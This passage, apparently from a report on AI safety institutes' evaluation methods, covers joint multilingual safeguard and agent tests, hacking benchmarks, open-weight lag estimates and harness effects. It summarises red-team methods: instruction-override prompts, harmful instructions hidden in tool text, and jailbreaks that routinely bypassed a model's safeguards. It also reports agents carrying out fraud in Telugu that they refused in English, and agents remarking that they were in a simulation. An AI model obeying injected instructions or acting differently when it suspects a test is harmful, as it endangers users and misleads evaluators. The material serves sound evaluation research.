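Neither case shows how often this happens. Working that out would require a list of every model UK AISI asked for, when it asked, and when it got each one, and there seems to be no public list. The cases that newspapers report are also likely to be the dramatic ones. If a developer handed over a model five days before launch instead of the usual four weeks, the institute would lose most of its testing time, and probably nobody outside would hear about it.

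Narayan's October speech included plans to amend a cyber security bill to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Failure to provide a model for testing is unlikely to count as either.

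## The international network's joint testing exercises

Members of the Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. These exercises come closest to a designed experiment on whether different institutes get the same results, because several members worked on the same models with the same tests. Most of the models were open-weight, so their developers could not refuse access. But the members mainly wanted to improve their methods, and in most of the tests one institute ran the models for all the others.

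| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, labelled A to F |
| Subject | School maths, reading, languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Agents: leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore for safeguards, with re-runs by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

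### November 2024: one model in three countries

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks (standard sets of test items). Their staff met weekly and recorded their settings, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used two harnesses, UK AISI's Inspect and the open-source tool Moonshot.

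One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the Americans got 96.4% and the British 94.8%. By comparing code and logs, the teams found that they differed in how they extracted the final answer from a reply and in how long they let a reply run. After they fixed this, Singapore got 96.2%. Its first error rate had been more than two and a half times as high, although the model was the same.

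Each institute wrote its own prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the US institute scored 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and the UK's 73.3. The US and UK margins of error were under half a point, so chance does not explain the gap between their scores. The US institute had spent more time on its prompts, given more prescriptive instructions and let the model reason step by step. Because its approach differed in several ways at once, it is unclear which difference helped.

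Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed the next exercise around them.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten languages. The prompts were meant to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information, infringe copyright or ignore their instructions. Another model, called the judge, decided whether each reply was acceptable, and native speakers from the member countries checked its decisions.

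*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that humans found an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded most often. The automated judge disagreed with the humans in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They usually disagreed about replies that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help, which the judge often accepted.

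Japan's results show how much the disagreement rate depends on what counts as disagreement. Its annotators labelled 400 of one model's replies and found 81 unacceptable. The judge wrongly accepted 40 of those, so it disagreed with the humans on 10% of the replies, always by being too lenient. The judge also failed to recognise 85 acceptable replies as refusals, and counting those raises the disagreement rate to 31%.

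Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with the same settings as Singapore, to check whether the computing environment affected the results. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japan didn't publish Singapore's scores for the same test next to its own, so its published results don't show whether the two institutes agreed.

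A second team would also have trouble with how the models are described. Vij and colleagues say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the open versions of Mistral Large have more than 100 billion.

UK AISI ran the hacking tests alone. It collected 800 attempts on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and 130,000 on a benchmark from France, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and read the logs in Inspect. They found this much quicker than reconciling different set-ups afterwards, as they had done in November, but it meant that no second institute checked the British run.

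### July 2025: agents that leak information or commit fraud

The third exercise tested agents. The members published a summary on 17 July 2025 and a full report later that year, which they reissued in January 2026. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Australia, which had no institute yet, drew on five outside groups, including the national science agency's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

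Singapore led the tests on leaked information and fraud. Two models, A and B, acted as agents, and two others, C and D, judged them. Each pair had one open-weight model and one closed model, and the members didn't name any of the four. The members ran the tests in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

Each agent got 156 tasks in each language, 77 about fraud and 79 about leaks. There were three kinds:

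| Situation | Tasks | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | 93 | Refuse |
| An honest user's task leads the agent to text with a harmful instruction hidden in it | 38 | Ignore the hidden instruction |
| An honest user makes a vague request that an agent could handle unsafely | 25 | Do the task safely |

In one of Kenya's fraud tasks, the user asks the agent to pose as customer service at the phone company Safaricom and get a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but carried out the task in Telugu.

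Singapore ran each agent once in each language and sent the results to the other members, whose annotators labelled them. In February the annotators had seen the judge's verdicts while they worked. This time Singapore hid the verdicts from them.

The agents used simulated tools, which caused some odd results. A simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub, for example, did not support common search commands, so correct searches returned nothing. Some agents also wrote that they were in a simulation. One made up a person's details for a social security application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent might behave more cautiously if it thought the application was real.

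### The pass rate and the discrepancy rate

The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did the right thing:

pass rate = tasks passed ÷ tasks scored × 100%

The discrepancy rate measures how often a judge and a human disagree:

discrepancy rate = tasks where judge and human gave different labels ÷ tasks that both labelled × 100%

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and human annotators pass four of them, a pass rate of 40%. The judge passes three of those four, plus three that the humans failed, so its pass rate is 60%. The judge and the humans disagree on four tasks, so the discrepancy rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.

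If the judge instead wrongly fails two tasks and wrongly passes two, the discrepancy rate is still 40%, but the judge's pass rate is now 40%, the same as the humans'. Checking only the judge's average can therefore miss many errors on individual tasks.

### Results by language and model

The table gives the pass rates as judged by the human annotators. The Japanese and Mandarin rows average each country's results across task types, weighted by the number of tasks, and the Telugu row is approximate.

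| Language | Annotators | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore, checked by Australia, Japan and South Korea | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | Japan | 52% | 25% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | South Korea | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | Canada | 33% | 14% |

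Model A did better than Model B in every language. Model A did best in English, and Model B did best in French. With 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points either way for a pass rate and about 11 for a gap between two languages. Model A's 24-point drop from English to Telugu is therefore well outside the margin of error, but its 9-point drop to Hindi could be due to chance.

South Korea did a stronger comparison by matching each English result with the result for the same task in Korean. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, and did the reverse in only 9. If language made no difference, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million times. But Singapore's staff had labelled the English results and South Korea's staff the Korean ones, so stricter labelling by South Korea's staff could explain some of the difference.

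A low pass rate can also mean that the agent was incompetent rather than unsafe. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they misused a tool. Incompetence can also raise the pass rate. Canada's team found that Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and concluded that this was because it was worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. If so, a more capable version of the model might be less safe in Farsi.

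The smallest groups of tasks gave the least reliable results. Only 13 fraud tasks contained a hidden instruction, and Model A passed all 13 in Kiswahili, 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. It seems unlikely that the model's safety varied this much by language. Translation errors or differences between the annotators are at least as likely to explain the gap.

### How well the judges did

Averaged across languages, Model C disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. Both were more lenient than the humans in most languages. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, the humans failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

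The average understates the errors because they partly cancel out. When Japan's team compared one judge with its own annotators on Model A's English results, the judge passed 66% of the tasks with a malicious user, while the humans passed 49%. On the tasks with hidden instructions, the judge passed 26% and the humans 66%. The judge's results therefore rank hidden instructions as the greater danger, the opposite of the humans' ranking.

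The human labels are also imperfect. On Model B's 25 harmless English tasks, Japan's annotators reported a pass rate of 28%, while Australia reported 12%. Singapore ran each test only once, so both figures should describe the same runs. Australia attributed most of the failures to broken tools, and Japan may have treated those cases differently. Without a proper measure of how often two humans disagree, it is hard to say how much of a 23% discrepancy comes from the judge's errors.

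Members also seem to have calculated the rates in different ways. Model D's overall discrepancy rate is given as between 23% and 41% in every language, but Singapore's detailed results for Hindi are 44% for fraud and 52% for leaks, and Australia's for Mandarin are 45% and 65%. Any average of either pair would be above 41%. Australia explained that some of its disagreements came from tasks that the annotators had marked "not applicable", which other members may have left out.

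The Korean pass rates have a similar problem. South Korea reported that Model B passed 22.41% of the fraud tasks and 18.37% of the leak tasks. Those percentages match 13 out of 58 and 9 out of 49, but no whole number out of the full 77 and 79, so the Korean team apparently left out 49 of the 156 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures would lower Model B's pass rate in Korean from 20% to 14%. Kenya's figures use all 156 tasks, so the apparent tie between Korean and Kiswahili in the table is misleading.

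### What France and South Korea changed

The original instructions asked judges to decide whether the user was malicious and then choose the description that best fitted what the agent did. France's team pointed out that the testers already knew whether the user was malicious, because they had written the tasks. The team removed that question and worked out the pass or fail from the judge's choice of description. It also asked the judge whether any tools had failed, which would help separate incompetence from caution. France tried the new instructions on a different model that it ran itself, but only as a proof of concept, and didn't publish figures on whether they made the judge more accurate.

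South Korea ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, where temperature controls the randomness of the output, and found no significant difference in safety. It then tested six open-weight models of different sizes. Larger models generally had higher pass rates, but in the fraud tests one large model did worse than a smaller model from the same family.

The Korean team used Models C and D to score all these runs and suggested that a judge's mistakes might explain the exception. The same doubt applies to its other results, since the judges' errors could easily hide a difference of a few points between two temperatures.

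### The hacking tests

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the EU office was one of the three members that ran them. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The three members tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 puzzles. They began with the same set-up: ten attempts at each puzzle, a temperature of 0.7, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each member then changed different settings, one at a time.

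Some of the changes were to the prompt. One new version told the agent to reason more, and another told it to work step by step and included a worked example. Average success rates on the puzzles were:

| Prompt | Model E, Intercode | Model F, Intercode | Model E, Cybench | Model F, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| More reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% | No figure |
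| Step by step, with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The standard prompt did best every time, but only by small margins. When the members analysed all the settings together in a statistical model, they found no significant effect from the prompt. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

Removing either the command tool or the Python tool also made no significant difference, mostly because the agents found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line when they had no Python tool. Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but the extra tokens didn't help because it tended to repeat itself. Model F was more likely to give up.

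Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same with 39. A second team that tried each puzzle once might get a similar total but would solve a rather different set of puzzles.

Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and it affected only one model. According to UK AISI's summary, Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose while Model E was largely unaffected, but the detailed analysis shows the reverse. On Intercode, Model E's score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. The summary probably swapped the labels, since several separate parts of the analysis show the effect in Model E. The members did not name the models, so outsiders cannot download them and check.

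### Faults in the test machines

The agents worked inside virtual machines (simulated computers) that had faults. To find the faults, the members searched the Intercode logs for error messages such as "Service unavailable", and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

In one puzzle, the agent had to download a file, but its machine couldn't look up the web address. Both models failed all ten attempts, although the members could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

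These faults could change which model looks better. Model E beat Model F on Intercode by 67.5% to 56.5%, but if each model had solved every puzzle in which it met a fault, Model F would have scored about 74% and Model E about 72%. That is the extreme case, because an agent can meet an error message and then fail for another reason, and the members thought better models would have found a way around most of the faults. Still, faults affected so many of Model F's failures that the 11-point lead is not good evidence that Model E is better at hacking.

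A reproduction on the same virtual machines could have missed these faults. UK AISI recommends checking beforehand that agents have everything they need to solve each puzzle.

### Whether the three sites agreed

The hacking tests were the best chance so far to measure how closely institutes' results agree when they test agents. Three members ran the same two models on the same puzzles with the same harness, starting from a common set-up to make sure their systems matched. But the published results combine their data and don't give separate scores for the UK, Australia and the EU. The statistical model has terms for token budget, tools, prompt and temperature, but none for which institute ran the test.

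This also weakens the findings about the settings. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests, for instance, a peculiarity of its computers would look like an effect of temperature. Publishing each site's scores on the common set-up would show whether this is a serious problem.

Of the three exercises, only the November 2024 pilot has a clear published comparison between institutes, and it covered school maths and reading. Its results provide little evidence about whether institutes would agree when testing an agent that runs for hours and can fail in many ways.

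### The United States and later exercises

The American institute helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis in the second, but it is not listed as a participant in the third. The third exercise's hacking tests still used the institute's version of Cybench.

There seems to be no public report of a fourth joint exercise. The Network issued guidance in July 2026, and the American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 together, but neither was a new round of tests by the whole group.

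## Separate tests of the same models compared

The American and British institutes have also tested the same models with different tests, which is replication.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as the American centre was then called, jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on method and interpretation, according to their technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They also tested older reference models for comparison.

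According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The tests in their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* left out safeguards. Both institutes worked on biology, but UK AISI did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot compare the two. The table gives the other scores, including those from the o1 report.

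| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" challenges from a set of 47 | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

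The American and British institutes' hacking tests gave opposite results on whether each new model was better than the older ones. Sonnet scored slightly lower than the older models in the American test and higher in the British one, while o1 scored ten points higher in the American test and ten points lower in the British one.

The Sonnet disagreement may be due to chance. The American gap of 2.5 points is one challenge out of 40, and the British gap is three challenges at most. The o1 gaps are only a little larger, at four challenges in the American test and fewer than five in the British one. The choice of challenges probably mattered too. Three of the four challenges behind o1's American lead were cryptography problems that no other model solved, so o1 might not have led on a set with less cryptography. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, so they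 had to adapt their agents.

The reference models' scores also changed between the two reports, although all four in the o1 report had been part of the November exercise. The highest British apprentice score among them rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, and the highest general reasoning score rose from 47% to 58%. The highest American score for improving a machine-learning model fell from 57% to 49%. Either the institutes changed something in their set-ups, or they left the highest-scoring model out of one of the comparisons. These changes within one institute's results are about as large as the gaps between o1 and the other models, so the 2024 results don't show whether o1 was better at hacking than its rivals.

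The institutes did agree that Sonnet's safeguards could be routinely bypassed. US AISI attacked them with public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and UK AISI used public and private ones. The effect was large enough to show up in both tests, though the institutes published no common measure of how hard the attacks were. Their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the prompt for the American automated grader, so another team could reuse it.

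### Measuring a lag in months

Several bodies have since used different tests to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The gap matters for security because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

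The usual calculation is:

lag = date of the test − date when a leading model first reached the same score

Evaluators usually take the open-weight model's release date as the date of the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method with a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier.

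Suppose an open-weight model comes out on 1 July and scores 150 on an index where the best closed models improve steadily by 1.25 points a month. If the closed models reached 150 on 1 January, the open-weight model lags them by six months. Now suppose the test was off by 2.5 points. If the model's true score is 152.5, which the closed models reached on 1 March, the lag is four months. If its true score is 147.5, the lag is eight months.

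error in months = error in points ÷ points gained per month = 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2

The same error does more damage when progress is slow. At 7.5 points a year, it would move the lag by four months.

In practice, the best score rises only when someone releases a better model. A small change in the open-weight model's score may make no difference to the lag, or it may match that model to a different leading model and change the lag by months.

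### Three estimates

| | CAISI | UK AISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May and July 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | The best one available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Tasks | Nine benchmarks for each model, on hacking, software, science and maths, with abstract reasoning for V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks, and simulated networks | An index that combines many benchmarks |
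| Leading models it matched | GPT-5 for V4 Pro; GPT-5.2 for GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex | Whichever model led the index on each past date |
| What counts as the same score | Similar ability in a statistical model | Comparable average results | The leading model is not significantly better |
| Lag | About 8 months for V4 Pro; about 6 for GLM-5.2, from the release dates | 4 to 7 months | 4 months on average |

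CAISI, the American centre, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, before it began reporting lags. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and announced that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December it published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

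For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the item is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. These scores imply that on an item V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

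CAISI puts the 95% margin of error on V4 Pro's score at 28 points. It found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points higher. At that pace, scores rise 28 points in less than a month, so random error in V4 Pro's score can explain only a small part of any disagreement about how far behind it is.

To find closed models that performed similarly to GLM-5.2, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task and ten runs at The Last Ones, its simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model can also get stuck on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even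 if it has the hacking skill to continue.

For each day in the period it studied, the research organisation Epoch AI calculated how far the best available open-weight model lagged behind the leading model. It looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. To test this, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It treated the leading model as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

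Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter, because a weaker model beats a stronger one in more of the resamples.

### One model with several lags

CAISI and UK AISI tested the same two open-weight models, whose developers also made claims about them. The comparisons below show how much the lag depends on the test.

| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
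| Developer's own results | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about 2 months | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, under 2 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5, 5 months | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Below Sonnet 4.5, about 7 months or more | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | No match given | Opus 4.6, 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5, 8 months | GPT-5.2, 6 months |

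CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used public benchmarks of software flaws and hacking puzzles, while UK AISI used its own 70 tasks. This is the best example so far of one institute replicating another's finding, but the two tests were not fully independent. CAISI ran its agents in Inspect, the harness that UK AISI built. The institutes also work closely together and published within weeks of each other, so one team may have known the other's result.

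The other rows can all be correct, because a model can be four months behind at one thing and eight months behind at another. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks but scored lower on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in a different programming language (44% to 60%), and on a test of abstract reasoning (46% to 63%). The estimated lag would be under three months if it were based on maths, and much longer if it were based on PortBench. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight when it estimated eight months. Whether equal weights are right depends on what the estimate is for.

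Results can also depend on whether the test items are public, because developers can tune their models to public ones. Epoch warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its index may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give nearly the eight months that CAISI found for V4 Pro. This may be a coincidence, since seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not held out.

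The bodies also define the groups differently. UK AISI and Epoch compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons often involve the same models because the best open-weight models have recently been Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open-weight. The measured lag also depends on which leading models are included. Epoch noted that companies sometimes hold back their best models, and a lag measured only against released models leaves those out.

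Epoch's average over days also differs from a lag measured at release. Suppose a new open-weight model is four months behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives two months later, also four months behind. Under Epoch's method, the lag grows by a day each day between the releases, so the average is about five months. UK AISI and CAISI would report four months for the same models.

The way a model is hosted can affect its score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's results to check the installation. UK AISI ran the open-weight models on outside companies' servers. The LessWrong analysis warns that some hosting companies run a degraded version of a model, which would make the gap look longer.

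The estimates also differ on the trend. UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The lag Epoch measured grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Both may be right, because UK AISI measured only hacking and Epoch's earlier period was almost three years long. On hacking alone, Epoch's newer estimate is close to UK AISI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind, a finding it dates to October 2026.

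Cost comparisons can also differ depending on which model an institute chooses for comparison. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with a large model, Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model with similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

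A model that is only a few months behind can still score far below the best closed models. Leading scores jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking because it matched a model from before the jump. Nobody knew how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos, and UK AISI said its result could not predict this.

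In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July but planned to release the weights later that month, so its lag depends on which release date is used. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and gives no lag in months. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

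The joint report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report from the same month gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report does not explain the difference, which is about the size of the error that moved the lag by two months in the illustration above.

### National interest and the American evaluations

Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess international competition in AI. When the centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement used the phrase "adversary AI", which South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated. Because CAISI answers to Lutnick, it has a reason to find that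 Chinese models are far behind, whatever its staff think.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, so its figure has an obvious bias too. CAISI replied that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. That is the right safeguard against cherry-picking, but CAISI's announcement gives neither the date nor a copy of the commitment, so outsiders cannot check it. One of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails the American models, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole set, including the maths tests on which V4 Pro did well.

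CAISI built PortBench and keeps its items secret, so nobody else can check whether the tasks are fair. An outside institute could run V4 Pro on the benchmark only if CAISI shared it.

Some of CAISI's later findings favour the Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but by May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for GLM-5.2's maths tests, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it. It also reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's agents 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. A centre that wanted only to make Chinese models look bad would have had little reason to publish these results.

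UK AISI's matching result for GLM-5.2 is better evidence than any of CAISI's own assurances, because UK AISI used its own tasks and is not responsible for promoting American AI. But the result covers only hacking. The closest outside check on the six- and eight-month estimates across all subjects is Epoch's index, and V4 Pro had no score on it in the data Epoch published in May.

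## Why the same test gives different scores

CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differs by more than two points from the score in its joint report with UK AISI, although the model and the benchmark are both public. Teams that repeat a public test on a public model often get different scores, and the gap is sometimes much larger than this. Researchers have found out why by changing one part of the set-up at a time and rerunning the test.

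### Different harnesses

Meta's LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from 2023, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared format for evaluation results, traces the gap to the harnesses, the software used to run the exam. Stanford University's HELM produced the higher score, and lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, produced the lower one. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff investigated the gap by running both harnesses and the exam's original code on the same set of models.

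A newer experiment, *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), shows how this can happen. A harness can turn a multiple-choice question into something a language model can answer in several ways. *SafetyRepro* ran Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three harnesses, including UK AISI's Inspect, with the same stated settings: 300 items, no worked examples and no randomness. The tests included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

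| Test | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | Not available | 91.0% | 68.3% |

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. Inspect labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM joins the question to each answer and ranks the combinations. Each harness also drew its own 300 items, which may have differed, but that would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. Inspect gave a higher score than HELM on TruthfulQA and a lower one on BBQ, so adding a constant to one harness's scores does not convert them into another's.

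Most attempts to rebuild a test come closer to the original scores than this. *dQwen3.5* (2026) scored other teams' models with its own harness and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points. Scores on two coding tests differed from the published ones by about 13 points because the original scripts generated the code or cleaned it up differently before checking it.

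Sometimes two harnesses use one name for two measures. Researchers who compress a model often check for damage with perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text (lower is better):

perplexity = e^(total loss ÷ number of units)

The total loss adds up the model's prediction errors over the text. Some scripts divide it by the number of tokens, while lm-evaluation-harness divides it by the number of words. Batzner and colleagues give both results for the same total. Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B gets 10.86 and 12.29. A researcher who compared a published 5.47 for Llama-2 with her own 8.79 for a compressed copy would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when only the denominator had changed.

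### Prompts and reading the replies

Li and colleagues also tested three small open-weight models, Qwen, Mistral and Yi, with 48 set-ups on each of four benchmarks. The set-ups combined four prompts, three numbers of worked examples, three sampling settings and two ways of scoring, most of them taken from common practice. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, every possible ranking of the three models appeared under at least one set-up.

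The method a harness uses to score answers can reverse a ranking even when the prompt stays the same. With the plainest prompt, Yi came first on TruthfulQA when the harness extracted an answer from the model's text, and last when it compared the probabilities of the listed answers. The researchers got the same two rankings on each of three different subsets of the questions, so the choice of questions did not cause the reversal.

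An evaluator who wanted one model to win could therefore try different set-ups until it did. This is a good reason for institutes to choose their set-ups before they see any scores.

Software can also change a prompt without the tester noticing. Chat models need each message wrapped in special markers, and programs don't all add them in the same way. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models in five programs that load and run models. One of the programs, LangChain, used the same weights and underlying engine as the baseline but prepared the prompt differently. This difference alone changed Llama-3.2-1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points, with no randomness in the replies.

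### Sampling settings

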